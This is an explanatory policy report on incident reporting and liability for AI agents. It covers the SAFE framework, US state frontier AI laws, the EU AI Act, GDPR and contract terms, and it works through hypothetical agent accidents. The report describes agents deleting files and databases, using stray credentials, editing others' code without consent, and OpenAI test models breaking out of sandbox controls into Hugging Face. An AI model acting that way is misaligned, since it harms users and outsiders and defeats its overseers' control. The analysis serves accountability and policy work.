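According to THE Journal, the evidence could include prompts, traces, tool calls, logs, settings, the versions of the model and its safeguards, outside software, identities, credentials, approvals and a full timeline. That list would cover most of the record of Dana's deletion, but it omits the state of the files before and after, the part of Dana's record that showed the photographs were gone.

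A member should record which credential the agent used and what access it gave, then cancel the credential so that the evidence store holds no working passwords.

SAFE would need records from whoever carried out the action as well as from the harness. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, told Axios that the harness is the agent's "flight recorder", but an aircraft's recorder is a separate device that does not fly the plane. Dana's harness approved the deletion, and a harness can also write a false log. According to THE Journal, one of the draft's review questions is whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tool provider had undermined a safeguard that everyone assumed was working. In Event B, that question would lead reviewers to examine the hosting provider's tokens and backups.

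An unsigned commentary, TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), warns that a list of required evidence also determines which incidents an institution can see. This is a real risk for small companies. With Claude Code's default event feed, a company would have no record of the shell commands its agent ran. SAFE could reduce this risk by accepting incomplete reports and treating the missing log as one of the failures to learn from.

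### The timetable

The deadlines below come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive. The dates assume that a member discovers the incident on Friday 2 October 2026 and that the deadlines run from discovery.

| Step | Deadline | Example date |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | 2 October, if possible |
| Notify customers after a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | 5 October |
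| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 8 October |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days | 1 November |
| Give an update on remediation | 90 days | 31 December |

A well-organised company can work at this speed. Anthropic published its account of its first three test incidents within six days of finding them. Google took nearly two months to disclose Gemini's hacks in testing, well past the 30-day limit.

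Google might still have complied, because the draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, makes the 30-day report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". Some exception is necessary, but a cautious lawyer can almost always find a legal constraint. A better rule would require the company to publish at least the date, the product and the reason for the delay.

The gap between the last two deadlines gives developers time to investigate the cause. Anthropic withdrew its explanation of the July incidents 47 days after finding them, so a report at 30 days would have come too early to settle the cause. The preliminary report should therefore describe only what happened, and the later update can explain why.

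### Applying the draft to the three events

The draft does not cover Event A because the agent deleted its own user's files and did not enter anyone else's system or expose anything confidential. It would exclude the GPT-5.6 deletions and the Windows junction case for the same reason. Dana would also have no obvious way to report the loss. THE Journal's list of proposed members includes developers, deployers, business customers, security researchers and cloud providers, but not home users.

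SAFE's advice might not help Dana either. For unintended access to real systems, THE Journal mentions possible recommendations such as blocking network connections by default and listing the targets an agent may reach, but Dana's agent acted only on the local computer.

Event B is a borderline case. The agent deleted the database of the company it was working for, using that company's own valid credential. The hosting provider is a third party, and nobody had authorised the deletion. A strict reader would therefore say the company must report it, but another could say the company had every right to use its own account. The 72-hour rule doesn't help the company's customers, because it covers exposed data, and this data was destroyed. Even if the rule applied, 72 hours would be too slow, because PocketOS's customers needed their bookings the next day.

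In Event C, the agent edited the volunteer's library through an employee's account that had permission to edit it. The volunteer had given that permission to a person, and nobody asked whether an agent could use it. The draft should cover this event, and it would if "authorisation" means the owner's consent rather than a working password. The volunteer would then hear about the edit as soon as possible, which is the most useful thing SAFE could offer an outsider, but SAFE gives the volunteer nothing unless the company is a member.

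### Three weaknesses and the drafters' answers

SAFE gives its members no safe harbour from legal claims. TinyFish's unsigned critique, *flight recorders without immunity*, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a victim's lawyers could demand the evidence a member had preserved. According to Axios, the drafters are relying on the security industry's habit of sharing threat information. Julien Soriano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback".

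That answer is weak because a company that shares threat information is usually describing what an attacker did to it, while under SAFE it would often be describing what its own agent did to somebody else. However, the critique overstates how much legal risk SAFE adds, because lawyers could often demand the same traces without it. SAFE adds risk by requiring the company to keep those traces and to write a report analysing its own failures. A safe harbour for that report alone would remove much of the deterrent.

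SAFE also cannot compel anyone to join. The Linux Foundation says this is deliberate, because the scheme is meant for learning rather than enforcement and leaves existing legal duties in place. A draft quoted by Axios would let government agencies take part only as "non-controlling observers". That may encourage companies to be frank, but as observers the agencies couldn't make a reluctant company hand over a log.

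The third weakness is that some major AI developers have not joined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were absent when the draft came out, according to SiliconANGLE, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still absent in September, according to The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*. The drafters have said that SAFE would treat open and proprietary systems equally and that no single vendor would control its findings. NVIDIA's handover of the alliance makes the second promise more believable. But the three companies hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

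Without these developers, SAFE could still learn a lot about harnesses, permissions and tokens. Its members include Microsoft and Amazon, and some have built the necessary recording tools. Uber's system reconstructs the chain from prompt to outcome for more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. But if a member's agent runs on Claude or GPT, only Anthropic or OpenAI can change how the model is trained or say whether other customers' agents have made the same mistake.

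### A report that different bodies could use

SAFE mostly covers evidence of how a failure happened, while the OECD's common framework concentrates on the harm. Dana could complete all seven of the OECD's mandatory fields without knowing what a harness is, but nobody could find the cause from her answers. CSET's key components for incident reports fall between the two, covering the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances.

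These lists fit together fairly well. The following template combines them, with invented entries for Event B.

| Field | Illustrative entry | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Agent deleted the live booking database, 2 October 2026, 14:20 UTC | OECD, CSET |
| Harm and severity | Bookings unavailable; recovery uncertain | OECD, CSET |
| Who is affected | 340 client firms and their customers | CSET |
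| Model, harness and settings | Exact versions; approval prompts off | SAFE; partly optional for the OECD |
| Access used | Token no. 18, full account access, now cancelled | SAFE |
| Evidence held | Agent's trace at the company; request log at the host; model developer's copy expires 1 November | SAFE |
| Confirmed so far | The host's log shows the deletion request | Added here |
| Still unknown | Why the agent used that token; whether offsite backups exist | Added here |
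| Shared incident number and next update | B-1002; 3 October, 09:00 UTC | Added here |

The incident number would keep the body that collects reports from counting the same loss three times when the company, the host and a customer all report it. Listing confirmed and unknown facts separately makes it easier to send the report early. An investigator can use the expiry date to decide which copy to ask for first.

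### What each audience needs

A user who has lost files needs instructions more than an explanation. Dana should stop saving anything to the `/data` drive, because new files can overwrite deleted ones that might still be recoverable. This advice is far more useful in the first ten minutes than after three days, so the product itself should give it as soon as the agent or harness detects the loss. Dana will later want to know whether the product was at fault and whether an update fixes the problem. The product maker can tell everyone who runs the same version, without knowing which of them lost files.

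The customers in Event B need to know which records are missing, from what date, and what to do until the records are restored. The first message can be two sentences long. If the company waits until it understands the cause, customers will discover the loss themselves at the front desk.

An affected third party such as the volunteer in Event C starts with less information than anyone else. A first notice to the volunteer could look like this:

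> Our AI coding agent edited your library on 17 November 2026 at 09:14 UTC without approval from you or our staff. It made one commit, `4c1e9a7`, through our employee's account. Your release 2.3.1 includes the commit, which changes how the library reads dates. We have stopped the agent and blocked its access to the account. We have saved its full trace and asked the model developer to save its copy. We have found no other edits but are still checking, and we do not yet know why the agent did this. We have not reversed the edit, because the project is yours and you may want to inspect it first. We can send you a patch today. You can contact the engineer named below with questions about the agent.

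The notice identifies the change precisely enough for the volunteer to check it without trusting the company. It also leaves the repair to the volunteer, since a second uninvited edit could make matters worse.

The affected third party may not be the person who made the altered software. Suppose a consultant's agent changes a copy of a library, written by a volunteer, on a client's server. The client has the damaged system, but the volunteer may get puzzling bug reports about code they never wrote. The volunteer needs to know exactly what changed and which copies contain the change. If an altered version has been released to the public, its users need a warning and a clean replacement quickly.

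The model developer needs the model version, the time, the session ID and, if the customer agrees, the trace. The request to preserve the session should go out on the first day, before the developer's copy can expire. If the developer keeps no copy, the customer has to decide whether to share its own.

An authority has to decide quickly whether an incident is serious and still spreading, so the number of people affected, the service involved and a reachable contact are more useful at first than thousands of lines of trace. Developers can send the details on request. The United States is still working out where such reports should go. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and soon afterwards it asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the process.

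Members of the public mainly need to know whether the same thing could happen to them. They should be told the product, version and settings involved, the number of known cases and the remedy. Researchers will want more detail. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* says insurers could also use incident information to estimate risks.

### When an incident exposes a flaw in software

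Some incidents reveal a weakness that an attacker could use elsewhere. The security industry usually handles these through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the details are made public once users can install it. Finders often allow about 90 days for a fix.

That is longer than SAFE's 30 days for a preliminary public report. Developers can follow both timelines if the early report leaves out the technical details of the flaw. They shouldn't wait for either to notify the victim.

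The victim and the maker of the flawed software often need separate messages. In the Hugging Face intrusion, which came from OpenAI's internal testing, the models used stolen credentials and zero-day exploits, according to SiliconANGLE. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not had time to fix. Hugging Face needed to know that an agent had got in, while the makers of any flawed software needed to know how it did so, because their other customers could be exposed to the same attack.

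Dana's accident also exposed a flaw that an attacker could exploit, because the harness ignored the link. Until a patch is ready, the product maker can protect people without explaining the flaw by making the harness ask for approval before every deletion. It can then publish the details with the patch.

Krell told Muncaster that vulnerability disclosure doesn't fit agents well, because when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there is no patch to issue or vulnerability identifier to publish. He is right about the model's behaviour, though many incidents also involve an ordinary bug like the one in Dana's harness. If a model tends to use any token it finds, months of secrecy will achieve little, because retraining may take a long time and may not work. Customers can protect themselves at once by removing stray tokens, so the developer should warn them early.

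One flaw can also affect several companies. Other harnesses may well make the same mistake with links as Dana's, and a user who complains to one product maker has no reason to warn the rest. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) observes that researchers, too, often tell just one AI developer about a flaw, or nobody, partly because they lack legal protection. It proposes a standard flaw report and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every company concerned.

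The Linux Foundation's Akrites initiative already does part of this work by coordinating fixes and disclosure for critical open-source software. Its backers include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*, so the developers missing from SAFE are willing to cooperate on vulnerabilities. But the volunteer's library may be too small to count as critical, and the volunteer may have to write the fix alone in their spare time. If a company's agent introduced the flaw, the company should send a tested patch with its report.

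## Which incidents does the law require to be reported?

A company could miss every deadline in SAFE without breaking the law. The laws written for AI incidents mostly require reports of deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses, so they don't cover nearly everything that agents have done to users' systems so far. General rules on personal data and cybersecurity cover more, because they apply whether or not AI was involved. But no law requires anyone to report ordinary versions of Events A and C.

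### Three state laws with one definition

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) came first, and the other two states copied its main definitions. A "frontier model" is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Whoever trains one is a "frontier developer" and must report any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

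- unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of the model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- the model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

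A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading its developer's or user's control.

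New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's *Public Act 0538* set different deadlines and recipients for incident reports.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Public Act 104-0538) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
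| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| First official summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

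As of December 2026, only California's reporting requirement is in force. Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July, and developers have until 2028 to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York originally set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million but later lowered them to be closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

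All three states require every frontier developer to report, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies that build a product around somebody else's model have no duties under these laws. In a case like PocketOS, the maker of the coding agent, the company that used it and the hosting provider would not have to report.

The deadlines in New York and Illinois are shorter than California's and harder to postpone, because a developer can't wait until it is certain that an incident has occurred. But unlike the FAA's rule for pilots, none of the three laws counts its deadline from when a developer should have known about an incident.

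The report is short and gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the developer to keep a trace or attach one to the report.

The reports are also confidential, and neither law requires the developer to tell the victim. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal where developers and members of the public, including victims, can file reports, as its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The volunteer in Event C could use the portal, but would have trouble showing that an unwanted edit to a small library was a critical safety incident.

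Employees may also report incidents. California and Illinois protect employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a substantial danger from such a risk or a breach of the law itself. New York's law has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). None of these three AI laws would protect an engineer who reported hundreds of deletions like Dana's, although general whistleblower laws might.

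### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing in July. California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising given how the law defines a reportable incident.

Nobody was hurt, so neither the clause on model weights nor the one on loss of control applies. The models did carry out a cyberattack, which is on the list of catastrophic conduct, but the known damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining clause covers deception. The models had got around the controls that kept them off the internet, but that isn't necessarily deceiving the developer. California's law would also have required evidence that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

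That last clause is a poor basis for a reporting system, because a company's lawyers could easily conclude in good faith that it didn't cover this incident. A stricter regulator might have argued that it did. The exception for tests covers only those designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. A model that can break into several companies unsupervised also arguably makes a catastrophic cyberattack more likely.

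Because of the same gap, the law does not cover Anthropic's test incidents, in which models reached real systems but injured nobody. It also would not cover the deletion of a hospital's appointment records unless someone was physically harmed.

SB 53 mentions smaller property losses once, in its whistleblower protections. That section has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of a model's weights that damages property. The definition in the reporting section omits property damage from such theft. Even if it were included, the Hugging Face intrusion would not have been covered, because the clause concerns only the model's own weights.

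Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. It might well have covered the intrusion, since it did not require anyone to have been hurt.

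SB 53's high threshold also conflicts with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before deciding on stronger rules. Its examples of risks that have become real include models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report those events. The report concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

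California may learn about some incidents indirectly. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A thorough assessment after July would presumably have discussed the intrusion, but its summary could leave out who the victims were and what the model did to them.

Developers' own promises could matter more, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and California can fine them if they don't. A company that promised in its framework to report every unauthorised intrusion within a week would have a legal duty to do so. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states' laws, describes holding developers to their safety commitments as an advantage of this approach. But a cautious company can avoid fines by promising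 very little.

AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, also argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That is a good reason not to tell developers exactly how to build a sandbox, but it doesn't justify exempting them from reporting a model's escape until someone is injured.

### What California may change

In August, a month after its models' intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

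Newsom responded to the incidents in September with an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and directed agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one on a state register of AI auditors. It did not change developers' reporting duties, because an executive order can't rewrite the definition of a critical safety incident.

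The recommendations followed on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

- wider safety incident reporting
- minimum standards set by the state for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment
- tested procedures for containing and shutting down a model, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
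- a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors

These are still proposals. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The announcement does not specify which further incidents companies would have to report. The legislature could close most of the gap exposed in July by removing the injury condition from the loss-of-control clause and adding a clause on unauthorised access to an outsider's systems. Neither change would help Dana, because her agent stayed on the computer and did roughly what she had asked. The proposed standards for *all* AI companies are more promising for ordinary accidents, because they could apply to product makers as well as the companies that train frontier models.

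SB 53's built-in review won't fix the problem because it doesn't cover the definition of an incident. The review requires a state department, from January 2027, to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. New York may be able to move faster because its new office can consider additional reporting requirements when it makes rules, without waiting for another bill.

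### Federal orders and a federal bill

No general federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. The White House task force's October demand for immediate disclosure doesn't create a legal duty on its own. To create one, Congress would have to pass a law or an agency would have to use its existing powers. A company that depends on federal contracts might comply anyway.

The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. KPMG's *State AI safety laws* (2026) warns that some state laws may face challenges under Executive Order 14365 or the White House's policy framework for AI. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could, so developers can't safely ignore the laws in the meantime. KPMG also suggests that the states' similar requirements could become a national standard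 in practice. Michigan and Massachusetts have comparable bills.

A federal bill called FRONTIER would go further than state laws. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds would require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer outside a test designed to provoke it, and loss of control. The post's author, who is not a lawyer, thinks any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox would count. If so, the bill would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

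All three states can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report, and Illinois could accept the federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

### Logs and serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act includes a duty to keep logs. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. These systems must record events automatically. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. By comparison, Claude Code normally keeps a transcript for 30 days.

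If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its provider must tell the national authority. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the Act, the provider must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers an incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. Before informing the authority, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect an investigation of the causes.

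These rules would suit many agent incidents, since they count indirect harm and don't require a malfunction. But they cover only high-risk systems, and an ordinary coding agent tidying a project folder isn't one. It could become part of one if, for example, a company had it operate a water supply.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The delay covers the logging duties and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the duty to report serious incidents will have little practical effect until those dates.

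Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Office has been able to enforce the reporting duty since August 2026.

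The Act doesn't put a number of days on "undue delay", but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does. Companies choose whether to sign the code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have. Signatories promise a first report within:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out
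- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Signatories then send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports should cover the chain of events, the root cause, and any related pattern of near misses. Signatories keep the records for at least five years.

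The five-day category is the clearest difference from California's law, because it can include a cyberattack that injures no one. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would fit this category well if the model was already on the EU market. If the model was still in internal testing, the developer could dispute whether the duty to report applied, although the code is meant to cover a model's whole life cycle.

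The code is less useful for accidents on customers' machines. A single lost folder is unlikely to count as "serious harm to property", and the model developer may never hear about it. But the code suggests that signatories make it easy for users and other outsiders to report incidents, and look for cases in media reports and on social media. A developer that searched these sources conscientiously would have found Crane's post about PocketOS within hours.

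### Personal data, cybersecurity and software products

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the most likely to require a report after an agent deletes something. Its definition of a data breach covers the accidental destruction or loss of personal data as well as leaks. Guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators mention accidental deletion.

Suppose the company in Event B runs booking software for European car-rental firms. The duties pass along a chain:

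1. The hosting provider tells the company that the database is gone, if the company doesn't already know.
2. The company tells the rental firms without undue delay, because it holds the data on their behalf.
3. Each rental firm then has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk.
4. If the risk to individuals is high, the firm must tell them too.

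The third step leaves room for judgement. A firm probably doesn't need to report a breach if it restores the database from a backup within an hour, but it may well need to report losing the only record of what hundreds of people have booked and paid for. Either way, it must keep an internal record of the breach. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving firms 96 hours to report and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches, which would exempt more cases like this one.

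American data-breach laws are narrower. They generally apply when an unauthorised person obtains personal information (California's law refers to its "acquisition"), so a company may not have to notify customers if an agent deletes the only copy of their data. Notice is more likely to be required if the agent copies the database to a public website before deleting it. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also disclose a cybersecurity incident, which can be accidental, within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

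In the EU, the NIS2 directive covers organisations in important sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. An incident is significant if it can severely disrupt the organisation's service or do considerable damage to others. A large hosting provider might have to report Event B, but the directive usually doesn't cover small software companies.

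The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report any flaw in their product that an attacker is actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects the product's security. These reports go to national cybersecurity teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the fuller notice. The maker must also inform affected users.

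A coding agent that people install on their computers is probably a product of this kind. The maker of Dana's harness would have to report the flaw, which was that the harness didn't check where a link led, once it had reliable evidence that an attacker had used it. An accident with no attacker is harder to classify. The Act counts an incident as severe if it damages the product's ability to protect important data, and a strict regulator could apply that definition to the deletion of Dana's photographs. But the Act's example is an attacker who slips malicious code into a maker's updates, so most makers will assume that accidental deletions don't count.

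### Who would have to report Events A, B and C

The table below applies the rules, including some not yet in force, to ordinary versions of the three events in which nobody is injured.

| Rule | A: user's own files | B: company's database | C: volunteer's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier AI laws | No | No | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No, unless the agent is part of a high-risk system | No |
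| AI Act, general-purpose models | No | Only if the loss is serious harm to property | Probably not |
| GDPR | No, for private files | Probably, if the data is about people and has no quick backup | No |
| NIS2 | No | Possibly, for a large hosting provider | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not | Probably not | Only if an attacker exploits a resulting flaw in a commercial product |
| US data-breach laws | No | No, if the data was deleted and not taken | No |
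| US rules for listed companies | No | Only if the company is listed and the loss is material | No |
| **Who must report in the ordinary case** | **Nobody** | **In the EU, the company to its client firms, and often those firms to a regulator** | **Nobody** |

Event B is reportable mainly because the database contained personal data. If the agent had wiped the company's source code instead, the GDPR would not apply, even though the loss might put the company out of business. The model developer and the product maker also have no clear duty to report Event B, so the companies best able to prevent a repeat may never receive a report.

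The photographs Dana lost were for clients, so if Dana works as a photographer in the EU, they are personal data that Dana holds professionally. Dana would have to keep a record of the loss and might have to notify a regulator, while the company whose harness ignored the link would have no clear duty to tell anyone.

The volunteer in Event C has the least protection. The company whose agent edited the library may have a contract that requires it to report such incidents to its customers, but it has no contract with the volunteer. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component of its product to tell whoever maintains that component. If the agent's edit introduced a security flaw, the first legally required notice to the volunteer may therefore come from a manufacturer that had nothing to do with the edit.

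## Who is responsible when an agent alters someone else's software?

A company that has no duty to report an incident may still have to pay for the damage. In Event C, where an agent edits a volunteer's library, the law doesn't require anyone to tell the volunteer, but the volunteer can sue over the damage. Courts have ruled on very few cases about AI agents, so any prediction of the outcome relies mostly on older law about contracts, negligence, defective products and hacking.

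### Cause, payment and investigation

After an incident, "who is responsible?" can mean who caused the change, who has to pay for it, or who has to investigate and report it. The answers often differ. In Dana's case, the harness helped cause the loss, but the product's terms may leave Dana with the cost, and only the product maker can examine and fix the harness.

Most agent incidents have several causes, so identifying them rarely settles who pays. Under a common legal test, a party's conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. PocketOS would have kept its database if its token had carried fewer permissions, if the Cursor agent had checked before deleting, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. All three factors count as causes under this test, so a court would also have to consider who had been careless and what the contracts said.

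The party best able to investigate an incident may not be at fault. Even if a court attributed the incident to the token alone, Anthropic would still be best placed to find out whether training had made Claude too ready to use any token it found.

| Party | In the PocketOS case | What it controls | Evidence it may hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | Training and the model's general behaviour | Test results; a temporary copy of inputs and outputs |
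| Product maker | Cursor | The harness, permission checks and default settings | Approval records; complaints from other customers |
| Hosting provider | Railway | Tokens, deletion rules and its own backups | The requests it received; the state of the backups |
| Deployer | PocketOS | Which agent to use and what it can reach | The agent's trace; internal rules on access |
| User | The person who set the task | The instructions and any approvals | The local transcript; what they saw and meant |
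| Owner of the altered software or data | PocketOS, and its customers for their bookings | Who may make changes | Versions from before and after; repair costs |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can handle this division of control, partly because victims can rarely trace a harm to a particular design choice.

### What users agree to

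A customer would naturally start with the contract, which usually favours the company that wrote it. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The providers consistently gave users rights in the tools' output and made users responsible for whether that output was correct and legal.

Some terms of service cover actions taken by agents. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, users rely on "Actions", which include "software manipulation", at their own risk. The terms limit Anthropic's total liability to $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. Anthropic applies these terms to Claude Code on its individual plans. A home user who lost a year's work after paying $20 for a first month could therefore recover at most $100 under the contract.

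Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, users who allow agents to run commands without asking accept all the risks, including "system outages, software defects, data loss, and security vulnerabilities". A version dated September 2026 also makes users responsible for evaluating every suggestion, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

Asking users to check an agent's work is reasonable when the agent suggests a few lines of code, but less so when it is marketed as needing no supervision. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the terms and documentation of four coding agents. They found that Cursor's documentation describes a product that evaluates and approves changes, while its terms still make the user responsible for that evaluation.

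Some contracts also require users to indemnify the provider, which means covering its losses if someone else sues. Treude found such clauses in Replit's and Cursor's terms. Replit's clause covers any loss Replit suffers because of someone's use of the platform. Cursor's covers claims that arise from unauthorised use, violations of the law or of other people's rights, or content the user submitted. If the volunteer in Event C sued the product maker, a clause like these might let the maker recover its losses from the company that ran the agent.

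EU law lets courts disregard these clauses in consumer contracts if they are unfair, and many American states won't enforce a waiver that covers gross negligence. Businesses get less protection from unfair terms, although large ones can negotiate. The clauses also don't bind people who never agreed to them, so Anthropic's $100 limit wouldn't apply to a claim by the volunteer.

### Negligence and the problem of foresight

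Someone with no contract can still sue for negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused a loss. In English law the modern duty comes from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 case brought by a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that she said contained a snail. She hadn't bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords held that people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to those closely affected by what they do.

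Foreseeability is the difficult part of assigning responsibility for an agent's actions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, and the user can't foresee them all. It predicts that negligence claims will become easier as the dangers become better known. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that this has already happened, because published incidents have made irreversible, unauthorised actions a risk that a deployer "knows or ought to know".

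That argument is persuasive for common accidents. A small company might have had a fair excuse for leaving a powerful token in a project file before April 2026, but the excuse was weaker once millions of people had read about PocketOS. The same reasoning applies to developers, since OpenAI had warned of destructive actions in GPT-5.6's system card before anyone lost files to the released model.

A negligence claim can fail because of the type of loss, even when the defendant was careless. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and they have disagreed about whether data counts as property. A company that loses a week's income because its database was deleted may therefore have a weaker claim than one whose server caught fire.

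### Product liability and the new EU directive

Under strict product liability, the victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California made an early argument for this rule in *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle. He reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers, which one injured person can't do.

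No American jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it isn't even settled whether American courts should treat AI software as a product or a service.

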